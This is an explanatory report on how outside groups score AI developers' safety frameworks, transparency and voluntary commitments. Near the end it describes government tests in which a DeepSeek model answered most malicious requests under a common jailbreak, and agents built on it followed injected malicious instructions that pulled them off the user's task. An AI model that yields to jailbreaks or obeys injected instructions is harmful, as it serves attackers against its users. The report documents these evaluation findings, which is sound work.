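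A more realistic comparison combines the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. This total, called the peer ceiling, is 54%, so a company with the median score of 18% could triple it by adopting commitments that its competitors have already made. The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. In risk analysis the ceiling is only 39%, which suggests that nobody in the industry has yet worked out how to do it well.

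Almost all the frameworks share some weaknesses. No company scored above 10% for looking for kinds of danger it hadn't already listed. None reached 25% for defining a risk tolerance, which SaferAI had singled out as the weakest criterion in 2024. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail something like a chief risk officer, a senior executive who oversees risk, and it scored 75% for this.

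Companies with similar totals can have quite different frameworks. xAI scored as well as Google DeepMind on identification and analysis but got only 5% for treatment, so its framework covered what might go wrong much better than what xAI would do about it. Microsoft was weaker on identification, with 7%, than on treatment, with 28%.

### Counting the companies that published nothing

The twelve scores have a mean of about 19%. The median is 18%, because Microsoft and Amazon, in the middle of the ranking, both scored 18%. These averages cover only the companies that kept the promise to publish.

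If we add the six companies in the footnote and give each a zero, the total stays at 229 but is spread over 18 companies, so the mean falls to about 13%. The median becomes 13.5%, halfway between the ninth score, NVIDIA's 16%, and the tenth, Magic's 11%.

| Companies counted | Number | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a published framework | 12 | 19.1% | 18% |
| Also the six named non-publishers, at zero | 18 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
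| Also IBM and Samsung Electronics, at zero | 20 | 11.5% | 10.5% |

The last row includes IBM and Samsung Electronics because they also signed the Seoul commitments, though Stelling and colleagues put them in neither the twelve nor the six. METR counted only twelve published frameworks, so there seems to be no reason to treat them differently from the six.

The selection rule can also make the industry look better when a company breaks its promise to publish a framework. If Cohere had never published its framework, it would have no score, and the average would rise to 20%, the mean for the other eleven companies.

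But the zeros in this calculation are a convention. They are somewhat logical, because SaferAI gives 0% for any criterion that a framework doesn't mention, and a developer without a framework has nothing that could mention one. SaferAI gave xAI zero in 2024 on similar grounds. Campos said then that xAI had published barely anything about risk and that he hoped it would do so within six months. Nine months later, xAI scored 18%. Although the earlier zero was a fair description of what xAI had published, it would have been a poor guess at what xAI would write once it tried.

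SaferAI has not scored Mistral or Zhipu AI against the 65 criteria. Either company might have internal rules that would score 20% if published, or it might have none. If the table showed a zero for either company, readers could not distinguish it from a score based on a document.

Giving the six non-publishers a zero affects the mean more than the median. If each got 8%, like Cohere, the mean for the 18 companies would be about 15% instead of 13%. The median would still be 13.5%, as it would for any scores up to Magic's 11%. So the lower median assumes only that these companies' frameworks would have scored no higher than Magic's. That is plausible for companies that missed a public deadline, but it is a guess.

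### Why Meta finishes ahead of Google DeepMind

SaferAI gave Meta 21%, just ahead of Google DeepMind at 20%. Other ratings put Google DeepMind ahead. The Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+ in July 2026. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers much more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what Meta wrote in its framework, which describes specific ways a model could lead to a catastrophe and the capabilities that would make each one possible. In one scenario, a model carries out an entire break-in to a large company's network without human help, even though the company has installed every security update and uses multi-factor authentication. This earned Meta 41% for risk modelling, the highest score of the twelve companies. Meta also made more detailed commitments to monitor its models after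 release. Google DeepMind covered a wider range of dangers than any other company but relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which commit it to very little.

When the July 2025 scores came out, Google DeepMind told TIME that the ratings didn't take into account all of its safety work. The complaint is understandable and true, but SaferAI left some of that work out on purpose. Campos acknowledged that Google did some good safety research and said it scored low because its policies contained few firm commitments.

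SaferAI's change of method probably affected the ranking as well. In 2024, when research papers and model cards still counted, Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). But the frameworks SaferAI read the following year were also new or revised, so the change of method can't be the only cause of Meta's rise.

The institute's grades by domain fit this explanation. On safety frameworks, Google DeepMind's C is only one step above Meta's C-. The gap is much wider on risk assessment (C+ against D+) and information sharing (B- against D+). A year earlier, Meta's 33% was the highest total on the Future of Life Institute's (2025) grading sheet for risk identification, which had headings much like SaferAI's. The institute therefore also found that Meta did fairly well on the kind of text that SaferAI scores.

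Meta and Google DeepMind are so close in SaferAI's table that their order means little. Meta leads by one point on identification and six on analysis, but Google DeepMind leads by seven on treatment, so these differences cancel out. Meta's overall lead comes entirely from governance, where both companies scored poorly, Meta with 15% and Google DeepMind with 12%.

### G42 and the limits of scoring text

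SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in their paper, but it is still a conflict of interest. They were also the only people who reviewed the scores.

The connection could matter even if the researchers didn't favour G42, because a company that took SaferAI's advice would tend to produce a framework that met SaferAI's criteria. G42 did best in governance, where its 38% was second only to Anthropic's. On the other three dimensions alone, it would average just under 20% and drop to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Its third place therefore depends on governance, which SaferAI didn't score in 2024, when it worried that doing so would count the same strengths twice.

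None of this shows that 24% is wrong. SaferAI published the passages and reasoning behind all 65 of G42's scores, so a sceptic can check them. Leaving G42 out would keep the median at 18% and lower the mean by only half a point. But G42's rank is poor evidence that it takes more care than Microsoft or Google DeepMind. The rank would be more convincing if someone outside SaferAI had scored G42's framework.

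A larger limitation, which affects all twelve companies, is that SaferAI scores only the text of their frameworks, not their conduct. Even then, a score mostly reflects whether a commitment is present and how fully the company describes it. Norvane could get good marks for defining a capability threshold even if it set the threshold too high for any dangerous model to reach. It could also promise an outside audit and hire an auditor who knows nothing about biology. Stelling and colleagues accept that their method can't detect either problem.

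A company can also change its framework when the text becomes inconvenient. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability, and in August it published a final framework without them. xAI's score fell from 18% to 16% between SaferAI's July and December results. The missing thresholds may have contributed to that, but a two-point drop hardly reflects the removal of thresholds that xAI's own model had exceeded.

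Each score also depends on judgement. Stelling and colleagues admit that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. Cohere, for example, leaves nuclear and radiological risks and models that copy themselves out of its framework, on the grounds that research on how likely these are to cause harm is still immature. Many people would disagree with Cohere, but it did give a reason, and it still got no more than 10% on the criterion for justifying what a company leaves out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 did better on that criterion. Since one criterion is a small part of the total, disagreements like this are unlikely to move Cohere far from the bottom, but they could easily reorder companies a point or two apart, such as Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

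The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Stelling and colleagues noted the new version when they revised their paper but did not rescore Anthropic, and the revised paper covers the same twelve companies. The new policy has a section on external review of risk reports, which would tend to score well under SaferAI's criteria. It also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and Stelling and colleagues are wary of companies measuring their own risk against their rivals', because standards could then fall across the industry. Anthropic's score could therefore rise or fall, and a small drop would put OpenAI, now only one point behind, in first place.

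## Trackers of who published what they promised

SaferAI does not score companies without a safety framework. Two nonprofits have instead started from the list of Seoul signatories, which includes companies whether or not they have one. METR keeps a public page of the signatories' frameworks, and by December 2025 it had found one for 12 of the 20 companies. The Midas Project, an American watchdog, graded the 16 original signatories in February 2025 and found that ten had not kept every part of the promise.

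### Which signatories have published

The table below compares two versions of METR's page, one from soon after the February 2025 deadline and one from that December.

| Signatory | Document | Early 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | published | published |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | published | published |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | published | published |
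| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | published | published |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | published | published |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | published | published |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | published | published |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | published | published |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | published | published |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | none | published |
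| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | beta version | published |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | draft | published |
| IBM | Summary of existing governance practices | no framework | no framework |
| Samsung Electronics | On-device AI Safety Framework | listed separately | listed separately |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | none | none | none |

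METR listed eleven frameworks in the earlier version, counting OpenAI's beta and xAI's draft. With the addition of NVIDIA's, METR counted twelve in a March 2025 report, and the total was still twelve in December. So some companies revised their frameworks in those nine months, but no signatory published its first.

NVIDIA, 01.AI and MiniMax all signed the commitments on the same day, three days before the Paris summit. NVIDIA published a framework within two months, but 01.AI and MiniMax still hadn't published theirs after ten, which makes signing late a weaker excuse for them.

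Ten of the 12 North American signatories have published a framework, but only two of the eight from elsewhere have, G42 and Naver. None of the three Chinese signatories has. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the problem isn't specific to China, since eight of the 20 signatories have failed to honour the commitment. The failure rate is still higher in China than elsewhere, where five of 17 have failed, but three companies are too few to say much about a country.

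Cohere, Magic and Naver all published frameworks, even though the Future of Life Institute has never included them among the leading developers it grades. Some of the missing companies might argue that they have no frontier model and therefore no severe risks to write about, since the Seoul text defines frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models. These companies could start from METR's draft sample, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*.

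METR also offers to help companies that are thinking about writing a framework. This is less of a conflict of interest than SaferAI has with G42, because METR's page doesn't grade the documents, and deciding whether a document exists leaves little room for favouritism. METR warns readers not to take a listing as an endorsement of what a document says.

The Future of Life Institute's index extends the record for Mistral and Zhipu AI to June 2026, and the institute found no framework from either. The index doesn't cover the other four developers, so it wouldn't show whether MiniMax, for example, published a framework in the spring of 2026.

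### Whether Samsung's framework counts

According to METR, IBM summarised its existing governance practices and did not publish a framework for managing severe risks.

Samsung is harder to classify because it published a document called a safety framework, but the document is about on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or another product instead of on a company's servers. METR mentions it in a separate note and doesn't count Samsung among the twelve companies that have published or the six that haven't.

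According to the text in AGORA, the signatories promised a safety framework "focused on severe risks", so the title of Samsung's document isn't enough to show whether the company kept its promise. A reader would have to check whether the document names severe harms, sets thresholds for them, and explains what Samsung would do if a model reached one. A policy about privacy and offensive answers on a phone would be a safety framework in the ordinary sense, but it wouldn't fulfill the promise.

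The document's scope matters too. If it dealt thoroughly with severe risks but only for models that run on devices, Samsung would have covered the models least likely to do severe harm, because models small enough for a phone are usually much less capable than those in data centres. This would be a serious gap if Samsung also built large models for its servers, but otherwise a minor one.

Outsiders have counted Samsung in different ways. Stelling and colleagues omitted it from both their lists. The paper on China must count it as a failure, because the total reaches eight only with both IBM and Samsung. METR probably has doubts too, since it would otherwise have listed Samsung's framework with the others. The safest count is seven signatories without a framework for severe risks, with Samsung as a possible eighth.

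Checking whether a company has published what it promised takes some judgement. Anyone can see that Samsung has put a document online, but whether it is the promised document depends on its contents. A tracker that records only yes or no doesn't show that someone had to make that judgement.

### The Midas Project's grades

Tyler Johnston, the executive director of the Midas Project, put the Seoul Commitment Tracker online on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. He graded the quality of each company's policy and recorded whether the company had done what it promised. The Midas Project (2025) announced the results nine days later. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

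According to ITU's summary of the tracker, six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. No company got more than a B-. A company could do everything it had promised in Seoul and still get a mediocre grade, because the commitments let each company set its own thresholds. The Midas Project found the thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, but it credited many of the policies with covering dangers that specialists worry about, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive people.

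The Midas Project's announcement named three of the ten companies that fell short: Meta, Mistral and xAI. METR's page of published policies had no framework at the time from six of the 16 original signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The Midas Project gave six Fs, probably to these companies. If so, Meta and xAI were two of the four that partly complied.

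The matching numbers could be a coincidence, though. If the Midas Project gave Samsung some credit for its on-device framework, one of the Fs must have gone to a company with a published policy. xAI, which had only a draft, would be an obvious candidate.

The Midas Project did not grade the four late signatories, Magic, NVIDIA, 01.AI and MiniMax. Failing them for missing a deadline so soon after they signed would have been harsh, but as a result the tracker's results do not show that Magic had a framework or that MiniMax had none.

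METR listed Meta and xAI as having published policies while the Midas Project was saying that they had fallen short. The two organisations weren't contradicting each other, because METR was recording that a document existed and the Midas Project was comparing that document with what the company had promised.

xAI's problem is easy to guess, since a draft is not a final policy. Meta had published a finished framework, but some of its promises were weak. For its more dangerous models, Meta promised protection against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google's framework of the same month had a different escape route, which was that Google might not follow its own protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones. The Seoul commitments contain neither exception. But the Midas Project didn't name Google among the companies that fell short,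 so a qualification of this kind may not have been enough to fail a company.

"Don't take the grades too seriously," Johnston wrote when he released the tracker, which he called "one opinionated take" on the quality of the commitments. His caution is sensible. Anyone can check whether a company has a policy, but the difference between a B- and a C is mostly Johnston's opinion of the wording.

### From the document to the company's behaviour

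Johnston also said that he considered whether companies had carried out their commitments, but only "in cases where there is evidence". There is usually little evidence beyond the occasional missing document.

The Seoul text makes this problem worse. The signatories said they would develop their frontier models responsibly and would "demonstrate how they have achieved this" by publishing a framework. But a framework is mostly a statement of what a company intends to do, so publishing one can't show that the company has done it.

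The signatories also committed to current best practices, including internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats. METR's page doesn't record whether they followed any of these practices, so a company could remain among the twelve publishers without testing another model.

Better access wouldn't solve the whole problem, because some promises are too vague to check. Stelling and colleagues complain that commitments in frameworks in general are often so loose that outsiders can't determine whether a company has kept them. Suppose thieves stole one of Meta's models, and an auditor with full access found that Meta had rejected a stronger security system because of its cost. Meta could reply that the stronger system wasn't commercially practicable, and the auditor would have no agreed standard for deciding whether this was true.

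### What publicity was supposed to achieve

In an online argument before the deadline, Johnston had given a reason to track promises that nobody can enforce. He thought companies would find it much harder to drop inconvenient safety policies than his critics claimed. He argued that a company that abandons a public policy looks untrustworthy to regulators, employees and business partners, and that large organisations find it hard to dismantle existing teams and procedures. He also suggested, less confidently, that a company that had used its safety practices to sell a product or attract investors might face claims of deceptive advertising or even fraud if it dropped them.

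Johnston drew a comparison with climate pledges. Nobody forces Apple to make its supply chain carbon-neutral by 2030, and doing so is expensive, but he thought there was a good chance that Apple would do it and remain a leader in its industry. He also disclosed that he worked for an organisation that wanted stronger self-governance by AI companies, which might have biased him in favour of the idea. He accepted that if companies could easily drop their policies, this would be a reason to pass binding laws.

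Most of these pressures work only if somebody notices. Johnston admitted that safety frameworks had not yet led to much public or political scrutiny, and said he was trying to change this. When he released the tracker, he hoped it would show outsiders that some frameworks were less credible than others.

Johnston read the frameworks and was disappointed. He saw little urgency or rigour, and thought the policies differed mainly in how vague they were. Supporters of voluntary policies had hoped for a race to the top, in which companies would compete on safety to attract talent and public trust. Others had hoped that companies would try out different safety practices and governments could then turn the best ones into law.

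Later events count against his argument. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. These four companies rank highest in the institute's index, so the retreat includes companies that had taken safety frameworks seriously.

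This is good evidence, though not a complete refutation, against the idea that concern for reputation is enough to make a company keep a demanding promise. All four companies still have a published framework. They may have found it easier to soften a policy than to withdraw it, which is roughly what one would expect if withdrawal is embarrassing and few people compare versions.

### When nobody updates the tracker

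A grade from February 2025 predates all of these changes. The Midas Project gave Anthropic a B- for a policy that Anthropic has since replaced several times. It judged xAI on a draft framework, and the final version left out the draft's capability thresholds.

Johnston planned to keep the tracker up to date for the foreseeable future, but other people have repeated the first results. ITU gave the February totals in its annual report for 2025, so anyone who relies on that summary sees the industry as it was in the week of the deadline.

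AI Lab Watch also covered only some developers. Stein-Perlman (2024) launched this scorecard in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, three weeks before the Seoul summit. He listed things that developers should do to make AI safer and assessed some of the leading ones against the list. He could therefore mark companies down for things they hadn't promised to do, but a signatory outside his selection got no score. He had no funding and no organisation behind him, and described the project as "just me".

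A year later, Stein-Perlman made a new scorecard with seven categories, redoing the content from scratch. He announced it on 26 May 2025 in his newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*. Like Johnston, he was uneasy about the grades. He wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why, in that case, the site had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing, and much better than any substitute then available.

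The reader had a point, since people remember a percentage more easily than the evidence behind it, but Stein-Perlman did more than give percentages. When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, he judged the new version clearly better than the old one but "totally inadequate", especially on misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The rewrite made the Midas Project's original assessment of OpenAI's policy out of date after little more than two months, while readers of AI Lab Watch could find out whether the change was an improvement. In June he argued that companies' reports on their own safety tests mostly didn't support their claims. Comparing a company's conclusions with its evidence shows more about its conduct than listing its frameworks does.

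He stopped updating AI Lab Watch in September 2025. Anthropic's version 3.0 came out five months later, so the scorecard's figures for Anthropic don't reflect it. The scores for Google DeepMind and Meta also leave out any changes since September 2025, but a reader who doesn't check the date could mistake those scores for current ones.

METR's page is much easier to maintain. When a company publishes a framework, METR only has to add a link, whereas Stein-Perlman had to read the document and reconsider his scores. METR added NVIDIA and replaced xAI's draft with the final version. But a simple list of links doesn't show whether companies have changed their commitments. The count of published frameworks would still be twelve even if Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their commitments to pause.

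## Scores for transparency and for the White House commitments

Academic researchers have scored several signatories that the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI leave out. The December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by a team from Stanford and other universities, gave IBM 95 out of 100 for disclosure and Mistral 18. Another academic team looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept their promises to the White House, and found it for an average of 53% of the items checked. Both teams scored only what companies disclose.

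### The 13 companies in the transparency index

Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers on 100 questions about each one's flagship model, with one point for each adequate answer. Thirty-four questions are about what went into the model, such as training data and computing power. Thirty are about the model itself, including its risks, and 36 are about how people use it and how the company monitors that use. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time.

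The team asked 23 prominent developers to each submit a report. Seven did: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team used public information to compile reports on six others it considered too significant to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The remaining ten got no score.

A company that didn't cooperate could therefore get a low score or none. Mistral submitted nothing, but the researchers scored it anyway because they wanted a European company. Cohere, Microsoft, NVIDIA and 01.AI declined to take part, Zhipu AI never replied, and none of the five has a score.

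Seven more signatories are missing from the index: G42, Inflection AI, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute. Wan and colleagues name only nine of the ten developers that didn't take part, so they approached at most one of these seven. The index covers eight of the 20 signatories. Cohere and Inflection AI had scores in the first edition, in 2023.

According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company declined because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a developer that sells to businesses, and another said its team was too busy. The first reason is weak, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

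### What the scores consist of

The average score was 41. The table gives the totals for four companies and the share of points each got in some of the categories.

| Company | Total | Data acquisition | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Amazon | 39 | 17% | 11% | 40% | 60% | 57% |
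| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 44% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 43% |

DeepSeek scored 14 points higher than Mistral, but at least ten of those points came from questions about training data, computing power and model design. On monitoring after release, which includes rewards for reporting weaknesses and procedures for security incidents, Mistral got three points out of seven and DeepSeek got none. The totals are therefore a poor measure of which company discloses more about safety.

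The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Some of this gap must reflect companies' willingness to disclose, since secretive ones are less likely to submit a report. But a company can also earn points by publishing new information in its report that no search of its website would have found.

Mistral's decline is hard to interpret. Stanford University (2025) reported that Mistral fell from 55 points in 2024 to 18, and described such drops as significant decreases in transparency. But Mistral wrote its own report in 2024, and the researchers have since made the index harder. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and 55 were completely new. Mistral probably became less open with the researchers, but much of the 37-point drop could come from the new questions.

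### How Mistral got a zero

The first question in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* is how the developer acquires its training data. A company can earn the point by saying which methods it uses, such as crawling the web, buying licences or generating data with another model. The researchers' sample answer is only two sentences long. Mistral says on its help pages, "We do not communicate on our training datasets," so the researchers gave the company zero.

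Twenty of the 100 questions are about training data, and Mistral scored zero on all of them. For 18 of the 20, the researchers gave the same reason, that Mistral makes clear it does not provide this information. None of these zeros is evidence that Mistral used dangerous or illegal data.

The other two questions are whether a developer names the main sources of the customer data it trains on and whether it explains how users learn about this. Mistral's terms of service say that it may train on the chats of users with free, Pro or student subscriptions unless they opt out, but the researchers decided that this did not answer the questions.

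A zero can also mean that the researchers missed something. They also used an AI agent to search for information about the six companies that had not submitted reports. For Mistral, the agent found material that the researchers had overlooked on 12 questions about use and monitoring. The researchers added the agent's findings and sent every company its draft scores, with a week for a first response. Mistral's zeros were therefore checked several times, but they still depend on what Mistral chose to publish and what the researchers found.

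### Why IBM scored 95 without a safety framework

IBM has the highest score in the index's history, although it never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. This is possible because the index has no question about such frameworks. IBM got full marks on all 34 questions about what went into its model, for example by disclosing that the model cost about $10 million to build. Customers and researchers may find these disclosures very useful, but they can learn almost nothing from them about how IBM would handle a dangerous model.

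The question closest to the Seoul promise is whether the company discloses its risk thresholds. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM says it will hold back any model that scores below 0.8 on AttaQ, its own test of how a model responds to harmful requests. The score averages seven categories: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information.

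This rule is clearer than some published safety frameworks because it specifies a number and a consequence. But none of the seven categories is specifically about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. A model can also pass despite a serious failure in one category, since scores of 0.9 in six categories and 0.2 in the seventh average 0.8. IBM deserves the transparency point for the rule, but the rule doesn't fulfil the Seoul commitment, because the signatories promised thresholds for severe risks.

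IBM could even have earned the point by stating that it had no risk thresholds. The same principle helped it on another question, about whether it had measured the effect of its safeguards. Wan and colleagues list IBM among three companies that disclosed such measurements, but IBM says in its report that it made no measurement before adding the safeguards, because its tests don't suit an unfinished model. The researchers accepted this explanation and gave IBM the point.

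IBM has a commercial reason to be open about its data, and this openness would probably win it more customers than a policy on biological weapons. IBM says transparency has been a selling point of its Granite models from the beginning. Businesses that build on a model take on some of its risks, including the risk that its training data was pirated.

### The promises to the White House

The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to:

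- test their models for dangers, with help from outside experts
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- mark AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- support work on problems such as climate change and cancer

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these promises into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken from the text of the commitments. A company earned a point for an item if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. Press reports and leaks didn't count. Two researchers scored each item separately but agreed only 76% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements largely to the vague wording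 of the promises.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. These are the results for six Seoul signatories that the Future of Life Institute has never graded.

| Company | Overall | Testing for dangers | Protecting weights | Rewards for reporting weaknesses | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 33% | 67% | 100% | 71% |
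| Amazon | 66.7% | 33% | 33% | 50% | 86% |
| IBM | 53.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| NVIDIA | 50.0% | 67% | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| Cohere | 43.3% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Inflection AI | 36.7% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 43% |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results, and either figure is the lowest for any commitment. The discrepancy seems to come from Palantir, a software company, which has full marks in the detailed scores but is listed in the summary among 11 companies with zero. Changing its score to zero brings the average down to 17%.

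Some of the points were easy to get. Companies that make no audio or visual models automatically got full marks on the promise to label AI-generated audio and images, which helps explain its 92% average. That promise accounts for four of the 30 items and four of Inflection AI's 11 points. Every company also got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

The two studies use similar methods and share some researchers, but they rank companies very differently. OpenAI came first on the White House commitments but scored only 35 points in the transparency index, while IBM came first in the index and seventh on the commitments. IBM earned many of its index points by disclosing details of its training data and energy use, which the White House didn't ask for. The White House did ask companies to share information with the government, and Wang and colleagues found that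 only OpenAI and Anthropic had done enough to earn that point.

### Why Mistral and Zhipu AI have no White House score

Wang and colleagues scored every company that had made the commitments, so their coverage depends on which companies the White House had recruited. Of the 16 companies, 14 are American, Cohere is Canadian and Stability AI is British. None are from continental Europe, the Middle East or Asia, which leaves out Mistral, Zhipu AI, Naver and Samsung.

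Some developers are most likely missing from the White House list because the US government wanted promises from developers in its own country and a few close partners. Companies from a much wider area signed the Seoul commitments. Nationality can't explain every absence, though, because xAI and Magic are American and aren't on the list either.

Ten of the 20 Seoul signatories made the White House commitments, and all ten are North American. The other ten have no score because they did not make those commitments. Zhipu AI, by contrast, is absent from the transparency index after Stanford's researchers asked it to take part and got no answer.

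### Disclosure and conduct

Disclosure scores can't show whether a company behaves well. Suppose Norvane, the hypothetical signatory, announces that it does nothing to protect its model weights from theft. It would still get the transparency index's point for theft prevention, because the researchers accept a statement that a company has no protections. A competitor that had excellent security but didn't disclose it would not get the point.

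The White House study has the same limitation, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so they could keep the other seven and still score zero on them. Wang and colleagues gave IBM no points for testing its models for dangers, but in its 2025 report to Stanford, IBM named two security companies that it pays to attack some of its models before release. IBM may have hired them after Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, or it may not have told the public earlier.

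Companies can also raise their scores without changing their practices. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index now disclose how they protect their model weights. Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement since the White House study partly to new disclosures that companies made for the index. Outsiders can question those disclosures, but the disclosures don't show that any company's security improved.

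A disclosure score may not reflect a company's bad conduct, even when that conduct is public. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Their rule was to credit a helpful step even if the company was also doing something that worked against it.

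They recommend that future commitments say what would count as evidence and require companies to report on their progress, perhaps after six months. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to what it says it has done, which gives outsiders specific claims to check.

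## Model tests and legally required filings

Outsiders can test any model that is available to download, even if its developer publishes no safety framework and answers no surveys. The American and British governments have tested models from DeepSeek and Zhipu AI in this way and published the results. The European Union and California also require some developers to produce safety documents, though regulators see more of these than the public does. There is little evidence of either kind for several Seoul signatories, including Mistral.

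### Testing a model without its developer

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, evaluates AI models for the US government. To test an open-weight model, its staff download the weights and run the model on their own servers, so they don't need the developer's consent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used this method to test a model that Zhipu AI had released that June, without using the company's online service. To check that they had set the model up correctly, the staff reproduced two of Zhipu AI's published results.

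Running a large model takes a lot of hardware, even if its weights are free. The government technology site MeriTalk reported that NIST asked in February 2026 which private companies could host open-weight models for CAISI's tests.

Testers can usually reach a closed model only through a service that its developer controls. Anyone can pay to use that service, but some tests require versions of the model that the public can't get. To measure the full abilities of American models, for example, CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off, presumably with the developers' cooperation.

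The drawback of testing without consent is that it usually happens after release. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated about three weeks after Zhipu AI released the model, by which time the company could no longer recall the weights. The four developers that promised pre-release access at Bletchley were offering governments a chance to find a problem in time to fix it.

### American tests of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI

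In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best.

The difference in safety was much larger. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but when testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards), it responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

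Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI had a political reason to choose DeepSeek, since the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. This motive is a reason to read the press release carefully, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong. Other researchers can download the same weights and repeat any test that uses public questions.

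In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, roughly level with GPT-5 (CAISI 2026). DeepSeek had reported results level with those of models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. The evaluation measured capability and cost but not safeguards, so it doesn't show whether V4 Pro resists jailbreaks any better than R1-0528 did.

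CAISI's July report on Zhipu AI was more favourable. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. These are some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | no result | 38.1 | 40.7 |
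| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

The two Chinese models score close to the American ones on GPQA, whose questions are public, but far below them on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Their developers may have trained them on the public questions, deliberately or not. GPQA may also be too easy to separate good models from very good ones. The hacking challenges are public too, but GPT-5.5 leads by a wide margin on them, which is weak evidence against the first explanation.

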